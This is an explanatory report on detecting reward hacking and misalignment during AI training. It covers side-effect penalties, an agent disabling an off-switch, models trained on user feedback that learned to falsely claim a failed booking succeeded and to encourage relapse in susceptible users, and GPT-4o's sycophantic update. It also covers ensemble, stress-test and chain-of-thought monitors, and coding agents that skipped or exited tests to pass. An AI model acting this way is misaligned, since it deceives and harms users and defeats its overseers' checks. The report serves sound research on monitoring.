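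Suppose the belt leads to a delivery van. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives a penalty of $2\lambda/3$ at every step after the parcel leaves, so it has an incentive to take the parcel off the belt to stop the delivery. A better baseline here is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted, because the parcel would have left in that case too.

Now suppose the belt leads to a crusher, and the robot earns a reward for rescuing a parcel thrown away by mistake. If the robot had never acted, the parcel would have been crushed, so after the rescue the robot is penalized $2\lambda/3$ per step for as long as the parcel survives. With $\lambda = 3$ and 15 steps left, the penalty totals 30 points. The robot can avoid most of it by collecting its reward and then putting the parcel back on the belt.

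Krakovna and colleagues tested both problems in small grid worlds, one with a sushi dish moving towards a hungry diner and one with a vase about to break. They scored the desired behaviour as 1 and the undesired behaviour as 0, a score the agent never saw. Without any penalty, the agents scored 0.8 with the sushi and 0.98 with the vase. The sushi agent scored 0 when the penalty was relative reachability measured from the starting state. The vase agent scored 0 when the penalty used the never-acted baseline and a version of relative reachability that also counts the time needed to reach each state. In both worlds, a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. In a third world, where the shortest path pushed a box permanently into a corner, the agent scored 0 without a penalty and close to 1 with relative reachability.

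The *stepwise inaction* baseline avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent then receives no penalty for leaving the rescued parcel on the shelf, but it does receive one for putting the parcel back, provided the comparison looks far enough ahead to include the crusher. But doing nothing is sometimes harmful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it anyway. The shop has a similar difficulty with its chat agent. A customer who gets no answer may well complain about the driver, so an agent that encouraged the same complaint would receive no penalty when compared with silence.

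*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced reachability with *attainable utility*, the best score the agent could still earn on each of a set of other goals. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these scores, compared with doing nothing for one step. The goals can be random, and as few as five were enough, since an action that ruins the agent's prospects for one goal often ruins them for many others. In the paper's grid worlds, the agent received a reward of 1 for finishing the task, and the experimenters recorded a penalty of 2 for the side effect, which the agent did not see. An agent that finished the task but caused the side effect therefore earned the full reward, while its true score was −1.

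Their simplest version failed when the side effect was disabling an off-switch, because the agent could do nothing for one step and still disable the switch at the next. If staying switched on is the only other goal and each later step counts 0.4% less than the one before, comparing single steps gives a penalty of 1, while comparing with an actual shutdown gives 250.

These penalties are hard to use outside small worlds. Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by looking at the hidden score, which a real designer wouldn't have. Researchers are still developing the idea for language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the attainable scores with ratings from a group of weaker overseers and adjusts the weight as losses come in.

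The shop could use the comparison as a monitor without putting it into the reward. It could send a random 5% of customers with late parcels to last quarter's checkpoint, then compare how often each group complains about drivers. This baseline is imperfect, but it is already available and doesn't require anyone to define what doing nothing would mean. The comparison could reveal the blame habit before any driver lost a bonus. The shop would have to run it, though, and to learn how the complaints affected drivers it would need the courier's records, but it has little commercial reason to ask for them.

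### When harmful answers please the user

Side effects can leave an agent's ratings unchanged, but an agent can also get better ratings by harming the person who gives them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, and repeatedly retrained it on its latest conversations, reinforcing those that users liked and discouraging those they disliked.

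In one setting, the model tried to book travel for a user and the booking tool returned an error. Users couldn't see the error themselves and tended to react badly when they heard about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs, and approved when it supported them. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

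Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers also trained models with simulated users who mostly rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement instead, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else. Some descriptions hinted that the user was gullible, but the effect persisted without those hints.

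Harm to 2% of users would barely change an average over all users, and standard tests didn't detect it either. On two benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and one for toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original. Even models trained only on susceptible users often showed no change, presumably because the benchmarks contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. Reading a random sample of the shop's conversations would be more informative, but a sample of 50 would miss a 2% group entirely about 36% of the time.

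Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking agent from lying about success, but the agent learned instead to talk users out of the trip, which was harder for the filter to detect.

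The simulated users rewarded harmful answers because the researchers had instructed a language model to imitate people who would. The experiments therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how common such feedback is. The researchers also didn't test whether any measurement changed before the harmful behaviour appeared, so the experiments don't give a lead time.

One plausible warning test is to send the same request twice, changing only the description of the user. If the two answers differ more from one checkpoint to the next, someone should read them. Williams and colleagues used pairs like this to study a finished model. The developer would have to run the test, because it needs conversations like those in training, which outside evaluators usually don't have.

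### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that had a related problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

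The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its shorter account, OpenAI attributes the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

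Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares versions of a product by giving them to different users, and the small group with the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. It weighed the testers' impressions against the good test results and released the update because users had liked it.

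The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The testers' unease before the release was the closest thing to an early indicator in this episode. But OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, so the false alarm rate is unknown. A sycophancy test run on both the old and the new model would have been easier to act on, and only OpenAI could have run one before the release. OpenAI later said it would add such tests to its release process and let problems with honesty, reliability or personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some updates to volunteers first.

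OpenAI published no figures for how much the ratings or the behaviour changed, but Meta did for a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would respond with a heart emoji. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised their frequency by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%. The model became more bubbly, and too much training on hearts led it to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!"

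The paper's introduction describes helpfulness and safety as maintained, but its offline scores for both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Meta could compute those scores before showing the model to users. The heart predictor alone would have given no warning. Across ten earlier models, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts, but Meta hadn't trained those models to maximise hearts, and the predictor sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

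### How much do people reward agreement?

These episodes suggest that people reward flattery and models learn to supply it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker tendency to favor agreeable answers in three public datasets where people had chosen between a model's answers. It was strongest in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%.

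Much, but not all, of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, voters in the Chatbot Arena dataset favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Training can magnify a weak preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as maximising a learned reward while limiting the departure from a base policy, with a parameter $\beta$ for the strength of optimisation. The policy that does this best is

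$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}.$$

Suppose a reward model learned the HH-RLHF preference as a flat bonus for agreement. The usual fitting method would set the bonus at $\ln(35.5/24.9) \approx 0.35$. With $\beta = 5$, the odds of an agreeable answer would rise about 5.9-fold, and a model that endorsed 10% of users' mistakes would then endorse about 40%. This could happen with a crude reward model, whereas a good one would give the bonus only when the user is right.

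Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy begins with preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any such training and another that failed to reproduce this result with OpenAI's models.

Replacing customers with an automated judge might not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose grading rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, so the result shows a possible mechanism rather than a typical effect.

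Personal information had a larger effect and required no training. Across 14 models, inserting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A shop whose agent keeps notes on its customers should therefore run its sycophancy test with the notes loaded. Otherwise the agent could pass the test every night while becoming more deferential to each customer it remembers.

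### An agent that changes its own data

The notes also let an agent affect its future inputs, and it can do the same through its customers. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines such a shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Its example is a news recommender that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience into one that is easier to predict.

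Suppose a recommender predicts 90% of clicks by fans of a single topic and 50% of clicks by readers with varied tastes. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 70%. If most of the readers with varied tastes get bored and leave, so that fans make up 90% of the audience, accuracy rises to 86% even though the recommender is no better with either group. It can also raise its accuracy by repeatedly showing readers with varied tastes the same topic, which turns them into fans.

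Krueger and colleagues built a simulation with both effects. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. A small neural network learned to predict clicks. In some runs, the researchers added *population-based training*, in which they ran 20 learners in parallel and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best every ten steps.

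With this selection, accuracy rose faster, but the audience also changed faster, and users' interests drifted further from where they started. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically dominated the audience. Each learner's updates corrected only its current prediction errors, so they did not reward it for making future users more predictable. Selection did, because it kept the most accurate learners, including those that had already narrowed their audience.

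Selection increased the shift only among learners with accuracy above about 60%. Below that, it was associated with less shift than ordinary training. The researchers had built the shift into the simulation, so the result shows that selection can speed it up, but not how large it is on a real platform. They also tried moving learners between audiences so that no learner would benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the recommender.

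The shop would create the same incentive if it ran several versions of its agent for a month and kept the one with the best ratings. One version might win because it had driven away the customers who complain.

Krueger and colleagues measured the change in the audience by the KL divergence between the original and current mix of users. In the example with two groups, the divergence is 0.02 when fans make up 60% of the audience and 0.37 when they make up 90%. The platform could see the divergence rise while accuracy was still at 74%, but only if it had recorded the original mix before the recommender started learning. They also measured how far each group's interests had moved, which is easy in a simulation. A real platform can observe only clicks, which depend on what it chose to show.

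Neither measure shows whether the agent caused the change, because customers' habits also shift at Christmas or when a competitor closes. To separate the causes, the shop could randomly assign some new customers to a frozen checkpoint and the rest to the learning agent, then compare who is still shopping there after three months. It would have to count everyone originally assigned to each group, because customers who leave stop giving ratings.

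## Can extra tests and training statistics give early warning?

Comparing the learning agent with a frozen checkpoint can show whether it is driving customers away, but this takes months. The shop needs quicker signals because the agent changes every night. It can pay people to grade a few conversations, score the same conversations with other reward models, or check the statistics that its training software already computes. None of these methods requires access to the agent's reasoning or its network's internal activity.

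### Trusted grades and split scores

The most direct check is to grade a random sample of conversations properly, with the delivery records open. Its main limitation is sample size. If the agent handles a share $p$ of conversations correctly, the share measured in a sample of $n$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

With $p = 0.8$ and 50 graded conversations a week, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so a real fall from 80% to 70% could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Halving the standard error takes four times as many graded conversations.

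The shop can make its 50 grades more likely to catch a trick that earns stars by drawing them from five-star conversations, where the trick will be more common. If 60% of conversations get five stars and the agent uses the trick in 2% of all conversations, always earning five stars, then the trick appears in 3.3% of the five-star ones. A random sample of 50 from that group has an 18% chance of missing the trick, compared with 36% for a sample from all conversations.

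Neither sample will contain many thieves. For safeguards that are rarely needed, a retention test that compares the agent's score with its best past score works better, because the engineers supply the dangerous cases themselves. Graders also miss anything outside the records they see, such as a driver's lost bonus.

Splitting the scores by task and customer group takes less work, since the shop already has the ratings. If it handles 1,000 conversations a night and 50 are address changes, a drop in their average score from 0.90 to 0.40 would show up on the first night, but a drop to 0.85 would take a week or more to stand out. Finer splits also produce more false alarms. With 20 task types and ten customer groups, engineers would have 200 averages to watch. If each has a 1% false alarm rate per night, they will get about two false alarms a night unless they set stricter thresholds.

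Splitting ratings by group still reveals only the groups whose ratings change. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot encouraged some users in harmful plans, and those users liked its answers, so their average rating would have looked excellent. An unexplained rise in one group's ratings is therefore as good a reason to read some of its conversations as a fall.

### When reward models disagree

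The shop could also train several reward models on its past ratings and have each score every new conversation. If the agent exploits a quirk in only one model, the scores should diverge. The same should happen with AISI's suggestion of one model for the wording of chats and another for order records.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what such disagreement can reveal. In a simple version of their model, each of $J$ evaluators gives an answer the score $q + c + u_j$, where $q$ is its true quality, $c$ is an error that all the evaluators share, and $u_j$ is evaluator $j$'s own error. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the average score and $D$ the disagreement, meaning the mean squared distance of the scores from their average. If the errors are independent of one another, then

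$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared error appears in the first formula but not in the second. If four evaluators have a shared error variance of 1 and individual error variances of 0.1, their expected disagreement is only 0.075, but the error variance of their average is 1.025. Four evaluators with no shared error and individual variances of 1 disagree ten times as much, yet their average has about a quarter of the error variance. Close agreement is therefore weak evidence that the scores are right.

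More analysis of the same scores won't help, because if the true quality of some answers falls by $h$ and the shared error rises by $h$, every score stays the same. As with the two shops that had identical records, the solution is an outside measurement.

Shared errors occur in practice. In one experiment in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), language models trained against a group of reward models quickly began to write shorter outputs with fewer numbers, which got high scores from the individual models as well as from the group. In another of the paper's experiments, the overlap between summaries and the documents they summarised doubled. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned school mathematics from the pooled judgements of several evaluators. Pooling made training smoother, and accuracy rose at first, but it later fell while the pooled reward kept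 rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

Simple counts of length, digits and copied text would have revealed the changes in the summaries. The shop could plot these counts for every checkpoint with almost no extra work, but it would have to guess what to count and then judge whether a change was bad. Wang and colleagues' log-reading detector doesn't need a list of things to count, but they tested it only on finished runs.

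How many independent opinions does a group of evaluators provide? If all their errors have the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Afrin and Shihab found an effective number of about 1.5 for a group of four evaluators, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, a hundred evaluators would count as only 1.8. But they measured the errors against another language model rather than the truth. Noise in that reference model looks like an error shared by the whole group, which makes the group seem worse than it is. Any mistake the reference shares with the group is not counted.

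The choice of reference model matters a lot. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reference models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, which are closer to the shop's conversations. On those prompts, an answer that one model scored highly tended to score lower with the other. Leaving a strong language model out of the agent's training is therefore not enough to make it a gold score.

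The proposed correction measures the errors against two references whose mistakes are unrelated, and keeps only the part that appears in both measurements. This worked in a simulation. On real mathematics problems, a guarantee based on 80 pairs of answers was too loose to be useful, and a precise one would take an estimated 100,000 pairs.

Shared error also matters more as optimisation gets stronger. If the agent picks the best-scoring of $K$ answers, and $v$ limits the spread of the group's average error, then the expected overstatement of the chosen answer's quality is at most

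$$\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

apart from any constant offset in the scores. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises this limit by 73%. The formula assumes that very large errors are rare.

A group of evaluators can still help. On 120 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each, selecting by the average score of five evaluators gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single evaluator's score, and it overstated the quality of the chosen answers less. But disagreement can warn only of errors that the evaluators don't share, and neither Afrin and Shihab nor the two training experiments report how early the warning would come.

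### Stress-testing the evaluator

Another approach is to change an answer's format or content and see how its score changes. The answer's value should depend much more on what it tells the customer than on whether it uses bullet points or paragraphs. If a high score depends mostly on the bullet points, the agent may have learned to raise its score without giving better answers.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn this into a procedure for language models trained against an automated judge:

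1. Take an answer $y$ from the current checkpoint and record the judge's score, $J(y)$.
2. Write five versions with the same content in a different format, for instance without headings, keeping the length within 5%.
3. Write five versions in the same format with altered content, by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information.
4. Use automatic checks of similarity and logical agreement to discard versions whose meaning has drifted too far from the original.
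5. Score the remaining versions, and call the average drop in score $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ for the format versions and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ for the content versions.

They then calculate

$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}} + \Delta_{\text{cnt}} + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and flag the answer if $G$ exceeds a threshold of 0.6. Suppose a reply from the shop's agent scores 0.8. If its score averages 0.5 with the format changed and 0.7 with the content changed, the drops are 0.3 and 0.1, so $G$ is 0.75 and the test flags the reply.

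The third step is the weakest part of the design, because a good paraphrase is just as good as the original and the fourth step removes versions that change the meaning a lot. A version with the wrong delivery date would test the judge's sensitivity to content much better.

The formula can also give out-of-range values when a change raises the score. Akter and colleagues say that $G$ lies between 0 and 1, but the drops in their own example of format exploitation, 0.31 and −0.12, give about 1.6. The test still flags that answer. If the drops were 0.1 and −0.2, however, $G$ would be −1 and the test would pass the answer, even though its score depended on format and improved when the content changed.

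Tests of the method covered all 32 combinations of four tasks (summaries, following instructions, refusing unsafe requests and long answers with citations), two sizes of Llama 3, two training methods and two judges, with samples from ten checkpoints for each combination. Three people labelled 1,200 pairs of answers in total. The stress test was used alongside two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, and the other looks for correct answers with increasingly faulty reasoning.

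The paper's headline figures are a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that people also considered gamed) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gamed answers that the detectors flagged). The paper gives the same figures for summaries scored by GPT-4 alone, but its comparison of detectors across all 1,200 cases gives 71.7% and 75.2%, which are probably a better guide to overall performance.

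In that comparison, the three detectors together had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.734. Without the stress test, the score was 0.694, so the test helped modestly. Disagreement between reward models scored 0.687 by itself.

Accuracy on these data is also a poor guide to the earliest stage of a failure, because people judged about 17% of the answers to be gamed. If the shop's agent used a trick in only 1% of conversations, detectors with the paper's recall of 78.6% and false positive rate of 6.2% would flag 6.9% of conversations, and only about one flag in nine would be correct. Akter and colleagues intervene in training when more than 10% of a batch is flagged. At these rates, flags would pass that threshold once the agent used the trick in about 5% of conversations, well after an onset defined as 2%.

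Many tricks don't involve format. The researchers built 150 cases each of confident false statements, sycophantic agreement and invented citations. The stress test caught 14%, 12% and 18% of them, respectively, while the correlation detector caught 67% to 71%. An unnecessary refund is a similar trick, since customers will like it however the message is formatted. The shop could write its own test by replacing the refund in a conversation with a polite and correct refusal and comparing the scores. But it can't ask a customer to rate the same conversation eleven times, so it would have to use a reward model trained on past ratings. The test would then reveal that model's weaknesses, which may differ from the customers'.

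An agent could also learn to pass the stress test while still gaming the judge. When Akter and colleagues fine-tuned models to do this, the test's precision fell to 65.9% and its recall to 68.7%.

### The reported warning of three checkpoints

Akter and colleagues report that the correlation detector raises an alarm a median of three checkpoints before the model's answers start to win fewer than half of human comparisons. In the middle half of cases, the warning comes two to four checkpoints ahead. The rewritten answers did not provide this warning.

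The detector raises an alarm when the drop in correlation between judge and human scores exceeds the average drop in an initial calibration period by more than two standard deviations. For summaries scored by GPT-4, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58, and the alarm came at the third checkpoint.

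This is encouraging, because agreement between the judge and people weakened before people clearly preferred other answers. But the paper's account of the procedure is inconsistent. It says no alarm can occur during the calibration period, checkpoints one to five, yet both of these alarms fall within it. It also says human labels are needed only for calibration and occasional audits, but calculating a current correlation with human scores requires collecting some. In practice, the detector is a repeated gold check that compares rankings instead of averages.

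Checkpoints also have no standard length. Three checkpoints would be three days for the shop and 15 hours for a product updated every five hours, but the experiments don't show that the same number would apply to either. Each run had only ten checkpoints, and the judge stayed fixed throughout.

The system needs little extra computing. The ten rewritten versions take about 0.8 seconds per answer, and the whole system adds 2.1% to training time. Initial calibration requires 100 human-checked samples. For a shop, the larger expense would be fresh human scores for the correlation detector, which needs them for as long as the agent learns.

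The paper also reports results for agents in games and robot simulators, but those come from six detectors other than the stress test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, describes these detectors in more detail. One compares the proxy reward with the true reward and another tracks the correlation between the two, so both need the true reward, which the shop can't measure. The six detectors' accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the stress test would work.

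### Outliers inside the reward model

A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its *hidden representation*, and calculates the score from that list. The score may be normal, or even excellent, while the representation is unlike those of the agent's earlier answers. Engineers can check for this without looking inside the agent, because the reward model produces the representation.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, designed a reward model to make such oddities easier to see. Let $X$ be the answers, $Y$ the record of which answers people preferred, and $S$ the hidden representation. Training maximises

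$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term rewards the model for keeping information that predicts preferences, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else about the text. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance.

When they plotted the representations, most of the answers that looked over-optimised lay far from the answers that the language model had given before reinforcement learning. They turned this into a *cluster separation index*. The first step is to group the current model's answers into clusters $C_i$ and find the centre of each. The next is to measure the distance $d_i$ from each centre to the nearest answer from before reinforcement learning. The index is then

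$$\text{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i,$$

where $|C_i|$ is the number of answers in the cluster. If 100 answers form one cluster at a distance of 0.5, the index is 50. If ten of them move to a cluster at a distance of 8, it rises to 125. The index also doubles when the sample doubles, so engineers have to use the same number of answers each time.

One run trained a 7-billion-weight model against an ordinary reward model and used InfoRM only as the monitor. The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The jump coincided with the appearance of the outliers, so it is evidence of prompt detection but doesn't show that the index gives advance warning. The researchers list delay as a limitation. The method also depends on having a reward model like InfoRM, because in ordinary reward models the outliers were only weakly related to over-optimised answers.

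Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a measure that takes account of how much ordinary answers vary. For an answer with representation $s$, the *Mahalanobis distance* is

$$D_M(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average representation before reinforcement learning and $\Sigma$ describes the spread. A difference of ten units is unremarkable in a direction where answers normally vary by ten, and very suspicious where they normally vary by one. The researchers flag an answer if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time under a normal distribution, and track the share of flagged answers during training. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers lay consistently further out than normal ones.

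However, GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, using a list of common patterns. In the 2024 work, these were excessive caution, departures from the user's request, and long stretches of repetitive or meaningless text. Answers this strange would probably be outliers anyway. A warm apology followed by an unnecessary refund might be too similar to the old answers to stand out. An agent that learned a new way to find lost parcels could also produce outliers without doing anything wrong.

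### What the optimiser's statistics can reveal

Training software computes several statistics at every update. One is KL divergence, which proved only a rough gauge of both forgetting and over-optimisation. *Entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s).$$

If the shop's agent is equally likely to grant or refuse a refund, its entropy is 0.69. If it chooses one option 99% of the time, its entropy is 0.06, whichever option that is. So falling entropy can mean either that the agent has mastered the task or that it has settled on a trick.

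The size of the gradient measures how strongly a batch of data pushes on the weights. A sudden spike may point to corrupted data or an unstable update. Gradient size is poor at revealing a rare trick, because the trick barely affects the gradient until its quiet phase ends.

*Importance ratios* are more informative about instability. Reinforcement learning often compares the current policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, such as the one that generated the data, and weights each action by

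$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

If an action's probability rises from 50% to 51%, the ratio of new to old probability is 1.02. If it rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, also by one percentage point, the ratio is 11, and the action can dominate an update. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, measures how concentrated the weights have become. A hundred equal weights have an effective sample size of 100, but if one weight grows to fifty times the others, the effective sample size falls to about 8.5.

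### Trouble confined to tool use

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes this problem in agents that use tools, such as a shop assistant that looks up an order in the courier's system. A tool's reply puts the agent in a situation that its own choices didn't fully determine, and the reference policy often gives low probabilities to the actions that follow. As training goes on, a growing share $\alpha$ of the data comes from these situations:

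$$d(s) = (1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{text}}(s) + \alpha\, d_{\text{tool}}(s).$$

The variance of an update grows with the average of $w^2$, so a few large ratios $w$ after tool calls can make the updates erratic while the overall averages barely change. Suppose tokens after tool calls make up 5% of the data, and their KL divergence triples from 0.02 to 0.06 while that of all other tokens stays at 0.01. The overall divergence rises only from 0.0105 to 0.0125.

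Microsoft saw this pattern in long production runs and reproduced it in a small experiment with an open language model. Engineers calculated the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio, $|\log w|$, separately for text-only contexts and for contexts after a tool call. This percentile stayed stable or fell in text-only contexts and grew steadily after tool calls, while loss, reward, entropy and overall KL divergence showed no corresponding spikes. The effective sample size followed a consistent trend, although it depends on the time window and batch structure. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the growth.

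The account gives a good reason to split training statistics by context, but it reports no lead time in steps or hours and no false alarm rate. The experiment was deliberately small and short. The claim that the signal comes early enough to matter in production is based mostly on the company's experience with longer runs, for which it publishes no figures.

Even a reliable warning of this kind would detect only *instability*, meaning erratic updates that can ruin a training run, not misalignment. Training can become unstable even when the reward is perfect, and an agent can learn to exploit a flawed reward through small, steady updates that look healthy on all of these measures. Microsoft treats reward hacking as a separate problem and considers it the more likely cause of late trouble when tool replies are narrow and predictable. Instability and reward hacking can still occur together, as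 they did in Verma's search agent, where an alarm based on the collapse would have caught the hacking late.

### The external indicators compared

Lead times in this table come from particular experiments and use different definitions of failure, so they can't be ranked against one another.

| Indicator | Failure it addresses | Data required | Tested lead time | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
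| Trusted grades | Reward hacking and common errors | Regular human grading with independent records | About 300 steps before the collapse of Verma's agent, but after accuracy had fallen | Rare failures and harm outside the record |
| Retention test | Forgetting | Fixed old cases, with scores from before the loss | One round in the telecoms agent, judged in hindsight | Cases that nobody included |
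| Scores split by task and group | Declines hidden by the average | Ratings labelled by task and customer | None reported | Tricks that raise ratings, and groups nobody separated |
| Disagreement between reward models | Exploitation of one model's errors | Several differently built reward models | None reported | Errors that the models share |
| Evaluator stress test | Exploitation of format | A judge that can score rewritten answers, plus human labels for calibration | None reported separately | Tricks unrelated to format, of which it caught 12% to 18% |
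| Correlation between judge and human scores | Exploitation of an automated judge | Fresh human scores throughout training | Median of three checkpoints, in Akter and colleagues | Errors that people and the judge share |
| Outliers in InfoRM's representation | Hacking that makes answers unusual | A special reward model and answers from before reinforcement learning | None established, since the jump coincided with the outliers | Tricks that resemble ordinary answers |
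| KL divergence, entropy and gradient size | Large or abrupt changes in the policy | Standard training statistics | None reported for hacking or forgetting | Whether a change is good or bad, and changes in rare situations |
| Importance ratios after tool calls | Unstable training | Action probabilities, split by context | Earlier than the overall averages, but Microsoft gives no figure | Reward hacking that trains smoothly |

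## Do reasoning and internal activations give earlier warning?

Most external tests detect a trick only after the agent has started using it. Engineers might get an earlier warning by looking inside the agent, if something there changes before its behaviour does. Researchers have looked for early signs in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, its replies to questions about a fixed example, and the numbers its network computes as it runs.

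Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Before sending a refund, the shop's agent might write that the courier delivered the parcel but that refunds usually earn five stars. An engineer or a second language model acting as a *monitor* can read this reasoning.

Engineers can also question the agent. They could show every checkpoint the same past conversation, in which an agent refunded a delivered parcel, and ask whether the refund was right and how the customer would have rated it. Because the conversation is fixed, any change in the answers beyond chance variation reflects a change in the agent.

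The network's *activations* are the numbers each layer computes as it processes a text. A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of activations that estimates whether some property is present, such as a judgement that the refund was unjustified. The weights define a *direction* in the space of activations, and a larger sum means the activations lie further along it.

### Reading the reasoning

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes a reasoning monitor that OpenAI tested in 2025 while training what was then its most advanced model. GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the records of a coding agent whose reward depended on passing automatic tests. The agent discovered two hacks that soon spread to nearly every training task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an error that made the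 system skip the tests.

A monitor flagged 95% of these hacks when it read the whole record, including the reasoning, but only 60% when it read just the actions and outputs. For the early exit alone, the figures were 93% and 40%. About 77% of the flags it raised from the whole record matched one of the two hacks. Some of the others probably pointed to different kinds of cheating, so the share of justified flags may be higher.

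The monitor ran during training, but it gave little earlier warning of these two hacks. OpenAI's researchers noticed the early exit at the same time as the monitor flagged it. The monitor flagged the skipped tests first, but the researchers think they would probably have found them soon after, because a hack that appears everywhere turns up in any small sample. The monitor probably helped more with hacks that worked on only one problem, such as decoding a leftover file that contained the reference solution.

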